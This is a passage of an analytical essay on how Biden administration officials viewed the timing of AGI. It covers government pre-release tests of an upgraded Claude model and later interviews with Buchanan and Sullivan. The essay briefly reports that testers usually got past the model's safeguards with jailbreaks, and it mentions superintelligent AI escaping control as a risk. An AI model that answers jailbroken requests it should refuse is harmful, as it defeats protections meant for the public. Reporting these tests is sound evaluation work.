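Many of the tests used the model as an agent, which could act through software tools as well as answer questions. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task and the tools. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, such as running a command. The program carried out the action in an isolated computer environment, added the result to the record and sent the full record back to the model. This repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

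| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Most of the percentages are shares of tasks that the model completed. The 57 per cent for improving machine-learning models is a score on a scale on which zero meant no improvement and 100 per cent meant matching the greatest improvement people had made.

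In the American hacking test, the new model scored 32.5 per cent on 40 challenges and the other model scored 35 per cent, the equivalent of solving 13 and 14 challenges. The institutes gave each average a standard error, which estimates how much the score might have changed with a different set of tasks. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error here is √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points. The gap of 2.5 points is well within that, so the result is weaker evidence against the new model than it looks.

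In biology, the American institute tested the model with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did much worse than human experts on most kinds of question, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools for analysing those sequences (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both institutes found that they could usually get round the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests that it should refuse.

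### What such a test can show about timing

The test is good evidence of what the model could do at the time. The model failed about two-thirds of the public hacking challenges and usually did worse than experts on laboratory questions, so it was not AGI. But the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum, because US AISI and UK AISI had only limited access before the release and spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost. They warned that users would probably find better ways to use the model, and called their work "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time".

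The test provides much less evidence about when a model might reach any higher level. Estimating a rate of progress requires scores for successive models on the same tasks. Comparing the new Sonnet with older models gives a rough idea of that rate, but the institutes said their comparison could not reliably rank the models because they had tuned their agents to work well with the Sonnet versions. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from that tuning.

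Even a clean series of scores would be hard to extrapolate. Suppose the best model solved 20 per cent of a set of tasks one year, 40 per cent the next and 60 per cent the year after. At that rate, it would solve all of them two years later, but if the remaining tasks were much harder, it might take ten years. Solving them all would show only that the model could do those tasks, while AGI requires nearly every kind of mental work. Testers would then have to write harder tasks, and nobody would know in advance how many more rounds they would need.

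The machine-learning test is the most relevant to AGI, because AI that could improve other AI might speed up progress. The score of 57 per cent shows that a model in 2024 could already make useful improvements to small systems. But the testers supplied the tasks and decided what counted as success. The test did not measure the ability to work out which problems deserve attention, which researchers at an AI company also need.

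The timing of the test limited how early the government could learn what the model could do. The institutes had access to it for a limited period before its release and published their results four weeks afterward. If BIS's reporting rule had been in force, the department could have learned of a very large training run up to six months in advance, but it could not have learned the model's abilities until the model was finished.

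In December 2024, AISI and its British partner published a test of OpenAI's o1 that again covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Kelly had said in July that the pace of progress was likely to continue, and repeated tests of this kind were the department's best way to find out whether she was right.

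## How Ben Buchanan and Jake Sullivan later described their expectations

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, discussed the memorandum with Gregory Allen at CSIS on 9 December 2024, six weeks before leaving office. Allen said the administration was "wrestling openly with what might come of things like AGI". That was generous, since Biden, Sullivan and Raimondo had not used the term and it does not appear in the memorandum's public text. Buchanan neither agreed with Allen nor corrected him.

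He explained the move from programs trained for one job to general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion". Shortly afterwards he said the new systems had "tremendous value to national security", "even if they're not general intelligence".

The remark about general intelligence gives a reason for adopting the models that holds even if nobody ever builds AGI, so an official could have made it whether they expected AGI in 2027 or in 2060. "Without getting into the AGI discussion" is slightly more revealing, because it suggests that Buchanan knew about that discussion. He also had a practical reason to avoid it. He wanted to persuade Pentagon officials, who could truthfully reply that their department had funded AI since the 1960s and used it all the time. His message was that this was good but "not enough", and a dispute about AGI would probably have distracted them from it.

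Buchanan made one claim more strongly than Biden had, telling Allen that the memorandum explicitly put AI on a par with earlier revolutionary technologies such as nuclear weapons. Biden had left readers of the public text to make that comparison themselves. Buchanan's claim was about AI's importance, and he attached no date to it.

### Reasons that officials leave out of documents

Allen then turned to the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China, which the government had justified by the Chinese military's use of American chips. He pointed out that the law requires an agency to state reasons that support its authority, but not every reason its officials have. He asked whether Buchanan was already thinking about large general-purpose models then, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

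Buchanan said he was already convinced that computing power was important before he joined the government, and had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that it mattered more than data. But he told CSIS that the facts about China's military were "kind of all you need", and added, "What else people were thinking about I will leave to them." When Allen said the 2022 rules would have made more sense to allies with the memorandum's preamble attached, Buchanan replied that he would not look to "dense regulatory documents" to explain why things are the way they are.

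An official who had helped devise the controls was therefore comfortable with a public justification that might be narrower than the thinking behind it. The memorandum may also have omitted some of its drafters' thinking. But unlike a regulation, which needs a legal basis, a presidential memorandum can set out whatever vision the president likes. If its drafters expected AGI soon, the law did not require them to leave that out. Buchanan thought the memorandum was probably the clearest statement of the administration's vision for speeding up AI and keeping the country's lead.

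Buchanan's main worry in December was electricity. He said the United States had the money, chips and data for the current kind of AI, but demand for power had not risen sharply for about 25 years and the country was out of practice at building power stations. He promised to use all 42 remaining days. On 14 January 2025 Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to offer companies federal land for very large AI data centres, aiming to have them fully operating by the end of 2027. The administration had finally set a date for something related to frontier AI, but it applied to the data centres, not to what their models would be able to do.

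### What Buchanan told Ezra Klein

*The New York Times* published Ezra Klein's interview with Buchanan on 4 March 2025, six weeks after Buchanan left the White House, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The headline and the introduction go further than anything Buchanan said. According to the episode description on Metacast, AGI "is arriving in just a couple of years", a view Klein attributes to people in AI laboratories, researchers who follow their work, and former White House officials. The headline implies that the government as an institution was certain, but Klein's guest was one former adviser to an administration no longer in power.

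Buchanan's forecast was still much bolder than anything in the October texts. He told Klein that he did not love the term AGI, but thought it would fit the systems that companies would build in the next couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. When Klein asked what those systems could do, Buchanan gave what he called the canonical definition of AGI, "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". He was not sure that AI would quite meet that definition within about four years, but he expected something like it, a system of remarkable breadth that would in some cases do better than people.

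Buchanan named a capability (close to AGI), a period (before January 2029) and a degree of confidence ("quite likely"). None of the officials had done all three in October or November. His evidence was the trend lines he had seen while at the White House, which he said looked very clear. The memorandum also mentions trends, but Biden concluded from them only that AI "may" become more powerful.

Klein's definition sets a higher standard than Buchanan's because it requires AI to outperform humans, not just match them. A system that drafted contracts, planned lessons and analysed satellite images about as well as an average professional in each field would meet Buchanan's definition but not Klein's. Readers who combined the definition in Klein's introduction with Buchanan's date would have come away with a forecast that neither man had quite made.

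According to *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, whose writer once worked for Klein, Buchanan believed that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. This summary is fair and perhaps better than the headline, because it replaces the term Buchanan disliked with a looser one. It also allows slightly more time, since the decade ends at least eleven months after Trump's term.

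Buchanan also told Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". He had not expected it "during our time in office", so dealing with it would fall to Biden's successors. This is the officials' plainest statement that they had been preparing for more than they described.

However, the statement gives less information about timing than it may seem to. "Our time in office" ended on 20 January 2025, so anyone who thought in October 2024 that AGI was more than three months away could have said the same. It rules out only very early dates. Only Buchanan's personal forecast sets a latest date, and his colleagues may not have shared it. In December he had declined to speak for them about 2022.

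Klein asked why, if the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, the administration had done so little beyond voluntary testing and chip controls. Buchanan answered that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He thought it consistent to "draw the lines on the graph and say that this is coming pretty soon" without a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for chip controls because he thought they were a good idea whatever happened and had to come early. The AI Safety Institute was meant to give whichever administration came next a way to manage the technology.

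Buchanan expected something like AGI soon and defended orders as modest as the memorandum's, which required AISI to test two models in 180 days. The modesty of the orders therefore doesn't show that the officials who drafted them thought AGI was far off. Buchanan's answer doesn't establish that the other drafters shared his expectation, either.

### Marcus's objection to the timing

In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero". He has long criticized the claim that large language models will lead to AGI. He called Buchanan's definition of AGI reasonable, so they disagreed about what AI would be able to do.

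Marcus argued that AGI needs several abilities that AI still lacked. It has to apply abstract rules to cases unlike those in its training data, reason reliably with abstractions, keep track of individuals and their properties without making things up, and understand complicated sentences. He had published the same list in 2001, and nearly a quarter of a century later he thought nobody had a principled solution to any item on it. He thought by far the most plausible future was that AI developers would solve some of the problems within three years and others much later. The other two possibilities he considered were that they would solve everything at once or never succeed.

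Marcus's clearest example was multiplication. In a study he cited, OpenAI's o1-mini often failed to multiply very long numbers, such as 20 digits by 19, though any good scientific calculator gets them right. He chose arithmetic because it shows whether a system has learned a rule, which it can apply to numbers of any length, or only patterns that resemble its training examples.

The example is good evidence that the models had not learned multiplication as a rule, but weaker evidence about Buchanan's forecast. Most people cannot multiply 20-digit numbers in their heads either. They use a calculator, and a model can too if someone connects it to one. Marcus anticipated the comparison and replied that AGI should not make arithmetic errors. But he had accepted a definition on which AGI only has to do what people can do, which does not require perfect arithmetic. His stronger point is that a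 system this unreliable at a task with a clear rule will probably also be unreliable at tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Marcus also complained that Klein and Buchanan had discussed none of the evidence for a slowdown. OpenAI had worked for more than two years on a model meant to become GPT-5, then released it as GPT-4.5 to mixed reviews. Grok 3 was fifteen times the size of Grok 2 but, in his view, had disappointed most people. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others in the industry had hinted that simply making models bigger brought diminishing returns.

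These were real setbacks for one method, but companies were already using another, the long reasoning that OpenAI had introduced with o1-preview. The task lengths that METR measured kept doubling for at least a year after Marcus wrote, so he was wrong if he took GPT-4.5 as a sign that progress in general was about to stall. That does not make Buchanan right, because a model can complete longer tasks half the time and still make the errors on Marcus's list. Marcus's two to three years run to March 2028 and Buchanan's period ends ten months later, so neither has ended.

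Marcus credited Buchanan with being more cautious than Klein. He approvingly quoted the passage about a 14-point plan and a later one in which Buchanan declined to say "I know with certainty what the answer is going to be in 2027". Klein then emailed him to suggest that Buchanan had meant he was uncertain about what to do, not about when AGI would arrive. Marcus added the correction to his article and conceded that Klein might well be right.

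Klein's reading fits the words better. In the first passage, Buchanan said that the technology "is coming pretty soon" but that he did not have a plan. In the second, he was talking about decisions that the Trump administration would have to make. He did admit uncertainty about timing elsewhere in the interview, when he said that AI might not quite meet the definition of AGI within four years.

Marcus thought that the wider policy, including chip controls and the building of huge data centres, rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was near. This is doubtful for chip controls. In December Buchanan had argued that general-purpose AI was valuable even without AGI, and China's use of American chips to develop nuclear weapons would have been a problem even if AI had stopped improving. Marcus's criticism is stronger for the data centres, because the case for the vast amounts of new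 power that Sullivan had called for is much weaker if models improve slowly.

### Sullivan's last weeks in office

Sullivan's later statements are much closer to his October speech than Buchanan's forecast is. In December 2024 he spoke in New York with Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a risk consultancy. According to the White House (2024) transcript, Bremmer asked what worried him most about AI companies and American security over "the next couple of years". Sullivan talked about helping small companies compete with the giants, and about how to keep the most advanced AI in the United States while still selling American technology abroad. He did not warn about AGI, though the question gave him an easy opening to do so.

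When Bremmer asked him about industrial policy, Sullivan said that if he had to pick one thing that made him nervous, it was whether the country could build clean power fast enough to stay ahead in AI. He gave no date for any AI capability. He said that he and his Chinese counterpart should be able to cooperate to keep AI risks from spinning out of control. Presidents Biden and Xi had just agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Sullivan said this simple statement had taken "months, maybe years" to negotiate, which suggests that diplomacy might lag if AI advanced as fast as some experts believed.

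A month later, Axios made Sullivan sound far more alarmed. Its article of 18 January 2025 opens with the reporters' own claim that the next few years will determine whether AI leads to catastrophe and whether China or America wins the race. The phrases about "potentially God-like powers" and progress "pulsing in months, not years" are also the reporters'. In a passage introduced with "To distill Sullivan", they write that America must quickly perfect a technology that "many believe" will be more capable than humans.

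Sullivan's quoted words are more limited. He said that failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", and he listed the spread of powerful weapons, the loss of jobs and "an avalanche of misinformation". He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer", and that people could seize the opportunities of AI if they managed the risks. Axios puts "catastrophic" in quotation marks in its headline and first line, but not in any sentence it quotes from him, though he may well have used the word. In the quoted sentences, Sullivan does not forecast what AI will do by any date, and he uses "could", as Biden had in October.

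The reporters had also spoken privately to other senior Biden officials and found them "unusually blunt" that every decision was meant to stop China from getting ahead in AI, whatever they said publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs. An expectation of AGI would help to explain this single-mindedness, but so would ordinary rivalry with China over a valuable technology. The reporters did not mention any private forecast of when AGI would arrive.

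The investor Marc Andreessen had told Sullivan that a national security adviser should think about the benefits of American AI spreading around the world as well as the dangers. Sullivan thought this was fair, because "I think about downside risk; that's my job". His answer is a reason to discount his tone, since someone with that job will talk about bad outcomes more often than their probability alone would justify.

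### "How AGI pilled are you?"

In August 2025 Nathan Labenz, the host of an AI podcast, asked Sullivan directly about being "AGI pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming, usually soon. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan said that the government had to take the possibility of transformative AI "in the next couple of years" very seriously. He added, "I took it very seriously when I was national security adviser." Asked whether transformative AI was inevitable, or certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, he said no. The date of the interview comes from a later rebroadcast, 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*.

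His reason, as in October, was that experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve. He therefore planned on the basis that early transformative AI was "distinctly possible". He thought it would transform the economy, society and national security if it came.

In his October speech, Sullivan had attributed the fast-growth view to "some experts". On the podcast, he himself called rapid arrival a real possibility. He also accepted the term AGI, which he had left out of the speech, after Labenz introduced it. But he gave no probability. He said that AGI was not certain by 2030, which someone who thought it 90 per cent likely would also say. Buchanan and Sullivan both used the phrase "the next couple of years", but Buchanan said "quite likely" and Sullivan said "possibly".

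Sullivan's priorities suggest that he leaned towards expecting slower AI progress. He sorted the effects of AI into security, economics, society and "existential" questions, and put most of his effort into the first three. He called the existential questions, which include a superintelligent AI that escapes control, "too imponderable at the moment". He said he tended to think in linear, concrete terms and struggled with ideas such as AI improving itself until a data centre holds a nation of geniuses.

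When Labenz said he took the existential dangers more seriously, Sullivan replied that he took them seriously too but felt less equipped to deal with them. He thought that solving nearer problems, such as AI-assisted hacking and how to help people who lose their jobs, would build the skills to handle the larger ones. Labenz observed that this depends on having enough time. If AI began to improve itself in 2027, a government still working on job losses would get to the larger problems too late. Sullivan's order of work makes most sense for someone who thinks self-improvement that early is possible but not the most likely outcome. He may also have preferred problems he knew how to solve, as Labenz was inclined to.

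According to The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said elsewhere in the conversation that the policy of competing hard with China while managing the rivalry could survive "even the advent of very powerful artificial intelligence". He is unlikely to have said this if he expected AI to overturn every existing arrangement between states, though he offered it as an example of his optimism.

### Eight worlds

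On 27 January 2026, Sullivan published a method for dealing with his uncertainty in a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Tal Feldman, who had worked on AI in the Biden administration. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* asks whether AI will advance to superintelligence or plateau for a long time, whether rivals will find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate what others build. Two possible answers to each of the three questions make eight possible worlds.

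Buchanan and Sullivan defined superintelligence as AI that far outpaces humans and can teach itself to become ever smarter. They contrasted it with "bounded and jagged" AI, which reaches a limit for a while and is excellent at some things, such as mathematics, but poor at others, such as judgement. The table shows the four worlds in which superintelligence is possible.

| | China races | China does not race |
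|---|---|---|
| **Copying is hard** | A contest like an arms race. Washington might consider a new Manhattan Project and the tightest export controls it can enforce | The United States leads alone and can slow down for safety, but other countries distrust it |
| **Copying is easy** | Superintelligence spreads to many countries. The United States concentrates on defences | A short American lead, which Washington must decide how to use |

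In the other four worlds, the stakes are lower and long-term industrial policy matters more than emergency spending. The first question repeats the disagreement Sullivan described in October 2024, but the optimistic view now extends to AI that improves itself, an idea he had struggled with on the podcast five months earlier.

Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds come from three questions with two answers each, so half of them contain superintelligence however likely it is. To use invented figures, if superintelligence had a 20 per cent chance and the other two questions were independent coin tosses, the arms-race world would have a 5 per cent chance. Sullivan and Feldman recommended thinking in probabilities but gave no probabilities or dates. They wrote that Washington "does not need another prediction about the AI age".

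Sullivan and Feldman would consider a Manhattan Project for AI in one of the eight worlds they describe. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended such a programme in November 2024 without limiting it to a particular scenario. Sullivan and Feldman would first want to know whether superintelligence is achievable, whether a lead would last and whether China is really racing.

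Two weeks after the article appeared, Walter Isaacson interviewed Sullivan for CNN's *Amanpour* (2026). Isaacson introduced the arms-race world as perhaps the most likely of the eight. Sullivan did not adopt that description, but said that many people, including the heads of major American AI companies, would say they were living in that world. He also said he was "not in a position to adjudicate between brilliant people" who disagree about whether large language models can lead to capable robots or whether that needs models of the physical world, and that the United States should bet on both.

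Sullivan also told CNN that his staff had been writing him memos about the Chinese company DeepSeek for well over a year before it surprised much of the world with a strong model in January 2025. This was not in the October texts, and it is firm evidence that officials knew more about AI than they published. But the knowledge he described was about how good one Chinese company already was, which intelligence agencies are good at finding out. It does not show that officials had better information than anyone else about when AGI would come.

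In *The Tech High Ground*, a later *Foreign Affairs* article, Sullivan (2026) called technology the central front in the competition with China and listed AI with semiconductors and biotechnology as one of several frontier sectors. Between October 2024 and spring 2026, he became more willing to use terms such as superintelligence, but his expectations did not move to either extreme.

### Who gains from talk of AGI

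The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, objects to the whole discussion. Its June 2025 report *Artificial Power* described AGI as a mythology that serves the industry. On this view, the promise of a world-changing system makes the largest companies' dominance look inevitable, helps them win public money and lighter regulation, and draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Marcus had similarly argued that companies need people to believe AGI is imminent to justify their valuations, and that they had fooled many officials without technical training.

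Klein chose Buchanan partly to answer this objection, noting in the description on Metacast that Buchanan was not connected to an AI laboratory. Buchanan told him that the trends he saw were not corporate hype and that he had no corporate interest when he observed them. However, much of the evidence that officials had about unreleased models came from the companies building them. Sullivan had also consulted company leaders, though he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had met sceptical technologists, investors and academics as well.

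A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to exaggerate, though the motive is a reason to check it. Drug companies have an interest in saying that their medicines work, and some of those medicines do work. Independent tests are the best check, and those published since October 2024 have generally supported AI companies' claims of rapid progress, though not any particular date for AGI.

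AI Now makes a stronger case about who benefits from government policy. Sullivan and Feldman conceded much of it in their article, writing that many American policies amount to "an implicit subsidy for the domestic AI industry", because export controls hold back its strongest competitors and steer private money towards American firms. When senior officials call AI leadership a national priority, investors expect favourable treatment and put in more money. Sullivan and Feldman thought this might matter more than money from Congress. An official who says in public that AGI is near may therefore help to speed up its arrival, whatever his motives.

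Some former officials later worked with the companies they had overseen. In 2025 Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had run AISI, and Tarun Chhabra, a White House official whom Buchanan had credited with helping to devise the 2022 chip controls. Press reports that year also named Buchanan as an adviser to Anthropic, so Klein's description of him as unconnected to a laboratory is accurate only for the time of the interview. Sullivan told Axios as he left office that he wanted to work on the relationship between government and AI companies from the private sector, and he then became a professor at Harvard. These ties are a reason for caution about what former officials said after taking such jobs, but they cannot explain what those officials wrote in October 2024.

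### Hindsight

Buchanan and Sullivan described their expectations after more evidence of AI progress had appeared. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which did far better than o1 on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek released its model a month later, and in February OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, which impressed Klein. Someone who thought in October 2024 that AGI was ten years away could reasonably have shortened that estimate by March without having concealed anything.

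People also tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Former officials have a further reason to do so, because foresight is flattering. Buchanan had less to gain from claiming it than most, because the claim invited Klein to ask why the administration had not done more.

Hindsight explains little of Sullivan's August 2025 account, which matches a speech he gave in October 2024, before any of this evidence existed. Both mention that experts disagreed, and both give some of the same years. If he had been rewriting his memory to suit events, he would probably have claimed to be surer than he sounded in the speech. His statement that he took near-term transformative AI seriously in office is therefore credible. He had told an audience of officers as much, though he attributed the view to other people.

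It is harder to tell when Buchanan formed his forecast. He said that he saw the trend lines while he was in the White House, which puts at least part of his evidence before 20 January 2025. That evidence could include o3, which OpenAI announced while he was still in office, eleven days after his conversation with Allen. His publications from before 2021 show that he already thought computing power would decide who led in AI, but this doesn't mean he expected AGI by 2029. Given what he said in December, he may have already held the forecast and kept it out of a discussion about adopting existing models, or he may have reached it over the following weeks.

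## The statements side by side

Officials' later interviews may be influenced by hindsight, so their wording at the time is the best record of what they were willing to claim in 2024. The table below compares eleven phrases from October to December of that year. One comes from the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) and another from its fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). The rest come from the memorandum, the speeches by Sullivan and Raimondo, and Buchanan's December conversation at CSIS.

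Some phrases fit more than one group. Sullivan's remark about "six weeks from now", for example, includes both a date and the word "could". A phrase with a near date counts here as a near-term claim even if "could" weakens it, unless the speaker presented it as someone else's view.

| Phrase | Speaker and audience | Capability or effect claimed | Time given | Confidence | Asserted or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
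| *Near-term claims* | | | | | |
| "will have significant implications for national security and foreign policy in the near future" | White House fact sheet, to press and public | Effects on security and diplomacy | "Near future" | Firm ("will") | Asserted |
| "Current and near-future AI systems could pose significant safety, security, and trustworthiness risks" | Biden, to federal agencies | Harm from misuse and accidents | Now and "near-future" | Possible ("could") | Asserted |
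| "could look fundamentally different six weeks from now" | Sullivan, to officers and officials | Change in one AI application | Six weeks | Possible ("could") | Asserted |
| *Magnitude without a date* | | | | | |
| "an era-defining technology" | Biden, to federal agencies | AI's importance so far | None | Firm ("has emerged") | Asserted |
| "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition" | Unnamed official on the White House call, to reporters | Influence on rivalry between states | None | Fairly firm ("poised") | Asserted |
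| "will transform the way our military trains and fights" | Sullivan, to officers and officials | New military applications | None ("on the horizon") | Firm ("will") | Asserted |
| "the potential to replace the human mind" | Raimondo, to AI safety institutes | Close to AGI | None | Possible ("potential") | Asserted |
| "tremendous value to national security" | Buchanan, to a CSIS audience | Usefulness of general-purpose systems | Present | Firm ("have") | Asserted |
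| *Hedges* | | | | | |
| "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" | Biden, to federal agencies | Further improvement | None | Possible ("may") | Asserted |
| "this could happen fast, well within this decade" | Sullivan, to officers and officials | Exponential growth in capability | Before 2030 | Possible ("could") | Reported ("some experts believe") |
| "it could go off the rails and lead to our extinction" | Raimondo, to AI safety institutes | Human extinction | None | Possible ("could") | Reported ("Some experts even worry") |

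### Firm about effects, hedged about ability

Officials spoke firmly about how fast AI was moving and how much it already mattered, both in the table and elsewhere. Three statements outside the table describe AI's speed without "may" or "could". In the fact sheet, the White House argued that AI was "moving too fast" and was too complex for the country to rely on a few large firms. In section 6 of the memorandum, Biden gave "the speed with which AI technology evolves" as a reason for the government to learn quickly. Buchanan told CSIS that the government had to keep pace with the technology "or we're going to be left in the dust".

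The officials were much less definite about where AI's rapid progress would lead. Three phrases in the table describe what AI itself might become able to do, and all three are hedged. Biden wrote that AI "may" become more powerful, Raimondo spoke of its "potential" to replace the human mind, and Sullivan attributed the prospect of exponential growth to other people.

The White House and Sullivan both used "will" to make firm predictions, but these were about AI's effects on diplomacy and the armed forces. Existing models can have such effects as more people use them.

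### What "near future" described

The White House applied "near future" to the implications of AI, and Biden applied "near-future" to AI systems. Neither used the term AGI, so it means little that they didn't apply the phrase to it. But they also didn't apply it to any particular level of ability under another name. A system slightly better than the models of October 2024 would have been a "near-future" system in Biden's sense.

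The administration's statements did not always include the time limit either. On the day the memorandum was released, Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser, also described its "fundamental premise", as "AI will have significant implications for national security" (Brainard, 2024, *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*). She left out "in the near future" and the fact sheet's reference to advances at the frontier. She used "in coming years" only to say when American leadership in the most advanced models would be vital.

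The evening before, the official on the press call had said that frontier AI was "poised to shape" competition. So the White House described one premise in three ways in about a day, and only one version included a time. Its staff would probably have been more consistent if they had agreed that a great advance was near. "Near future" looks more like one writer's choice of phrase than an estimate that anyone had debated.

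### The scenario with a date

Only one passage in the table puts a date on a large increase in what AI can do. Sullivan gave that date, "well within this decade", as the belief of some experts. The other officials offered no dated scenario, their own or anyone else's, so any pattern of attributing such dates to others rests on one passage in one speech.

In the same speech, Sullivan said "He's right" of Biden's line about technological change in the next ten years, but "if they're right" of the experts who expected exponential growth in AI. He was willing to endorse a claim with a time frame about technology in general, but not the one about AI. It is therefore unlikely that he mentioned the experts merely out of politeness, as a speaker might say "some would argue" before giving his own opinion.

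Raimondo also attributed her most extreme scenario, extinction, to experts. She gave no date for it, so it doesn't strengthen the pattern about dates, but the attribution suggests that the two officials had a similar sense of which claims were too strong to make in their own names.

### How a hedge becomes a forecast

Sullivan's passage on the fast-growth view contains four hedges: "some experts believe", "this could happen fast", "if they're right" and "we could be on the cusp". Suppose a reporter with little space wrote this:

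> Sullivan said that AI capabilities "will continue to grow exponentially", "well within this decade".

The quoted words are all Sullivan's and in the right order, but omitting "some experts believe" turns "will" from a description of the experts' belief into his own prediction. The quotation also loses "could," which was in the part of the sentence that the reporter cut. In the table, the invented sentence would go with the near-term claims, with "will" in the confidence column and "asserted" in the last one.

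Applying the same method to Sullivan's next paragraph produces the opposite forecast. A reporter could accurately quote him as saying that AI "has or soon will plateau". He cannot have been predicting both, but someone who read only one of the two reports could not know that.

Readers can avoid this mistake by asking what would make each statement true. For example, Sullivan's statement that some experts believed AI would grow exponentially was true if such experts existed, whether or not AI kept improving.

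Ezra Klein's interview with Buchanan has a similar problem. In the description on Metacast, Klein writes that AGI "is arriving in just a couple of years", then adds, "That's what people tell me". Quoting only the first sentence would drop the attribution, and the episode's title also drops it by saying that the government "knows".

A GreaterWrong user later posted an excerpt of the interview under the title *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* and recommended it as a look back at "what the Biden admin was thinking". In the excerpt, Buchanan says the administration was preparing for something that would not arrive during its time in office. The "two- to three-year time frame" is in Klein's reply, but a reader of the excerpt could easily mistake it for the administration's. Buchanan gave his own forecast elsewhere in the interview.

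### What the drafters said about the wording

Two people who worked on the memorandum have since discussed it on the podcast ChinaTalk. One of them, Teddy Collins, helped write it and had spent five years at the AI company DeepMind before joining the Biden White House. In the episode *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, he said that when the White House asked people in the Defense Department and intelligence agencies about AI, they would agree that it was a very big deal, then name one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 per cent in the next 18 months.

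Collins thought this missed the point if AI was going to matter as much as electricity. If AI saves 30 per cent of the time on an intelligence report that takes an office ten days to write, the office produces the same report for the same readers in seven. Collins wanted officials to ask whether they would still need that report, or an office organised to write it.

He also pointed out that agencies had usually built a separate system for each task, leaving them with many "bespoke, narrow capabilities". A general-purpose model costs so much to develop that offices have to pool their resources. Biden makes nearly the same argument in paragraph (g) of the memorandum. The drafters therefore probably meant that passage as advice on how to organise agencies, so it is poor evidence of how far they thought AI would go.

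Buchanan discussed the line about a "paradigm shift within the AI field" in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025. As he had at CSIS, he presented it as an answer to officials who said they already used AI. He wanted agencies to start using each new commercial model soon after its release, including on classified networks, and to redesign their work around it.

His memory of the wording was less reliable. In December 2024 he told CSIS that the memorandum, which he had worked on, contained "a direct quote" about a paradigm shift "to AI" as well as one within it. Biden actually contrasted the shift within the field with "an increase in AI use throughout society", which is a milder claim. The error hardly matters to the policy.

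### Real uncertainty

The simplest explanation for the cautious wording is that officials didn't know what would happen. Biden wrote that certainty was impossible, and Sullivan described the disagreement among experts at length. Sullivan gave much the same account ten months later on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, when he no longer needed anyone's approval for his words. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked him directly how convinced he was about AGI, and his impression was that Sullivan recognised "the profound uncertainties" of the technology.

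Collins was also out of government when he spoke to ChinaTalk. He proposed to "set aside the term AGI" and talked instead about transformative capabilities that "some people think could emerge in the relatively near future". Sullivan had spoken in a very similar way in October 2024, although no agency was reviewing Collins's remarks. Collins complained that officials were blind to "the long tail" of transformative possibilities. If he meant the phrase in its statistical sense, which refers to outcomes that are individually unlikely, he wanted agencies to prepare for dramatic change without being sure that it was coming.

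Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive doesn't explain why the memorandum leaves out the term. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used it that November without knowing when AGI would arrive. Uncertainty also doesn't explain why Biden gave the difficulty of prediction one clause when Sullivan, on the same day, gave it several paragraphs. If Biden was uncertain, he could have told agencies that experts disagreed, described both views, and asked for plans that suited each. Sullivan said he wanted the government ready for the whole range of possibilities, but the memorandum does not set out that range.

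### Drafting across agencies

The memorandum may instead be cautious because many agencies reviewed it. An official on the White House press call said that the policy process had taken "the last year or so" and that a group of lawyers had worked alongside it. Buchanan, discussing the 2022 chip controls, told ChinaTalk that everything in government was "a slog sometimes". He recalled making a point in one meeting and being told that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, while the others were there to deal with practice.

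Collins's account makes the explanation more plausible. If agency officials were thinking about a 30 per cent improvement in one process, they would probably have objected to a presidential memorandum predicting machines as capable as people, but might have accepted a sentence saying that AI "may" become more powerful.

If reviewers caused the caution, texts with fewer reviewers should be bolder, and some were. Raimondo made the strongest claim in the table in a speech for her own department, and the White House used "will" in a fact sheet where Biden had used "could" and "may". But Brainard's short statement was milder than the fact sheet. Sullivan presumably had more freedom in a speech than in a presidential order, yet he said more about uncertainty than Biden did. Buchanan avoided "the AGI discussion" in a live conversation, where no agency could have edited him.

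Neither Buchanan nor Collins has said that the drafters ever put a forecast in the memorandum, or that an agency removed one. When a panellist suggested that the memorandum and the 2023 executive order might have come from different administrations, Buchanan told CSIS that the same people had written them. That suggests a small group of writers with many reviewers, but it does not show what the reviewers changed.

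### Expectations kept out of public texts

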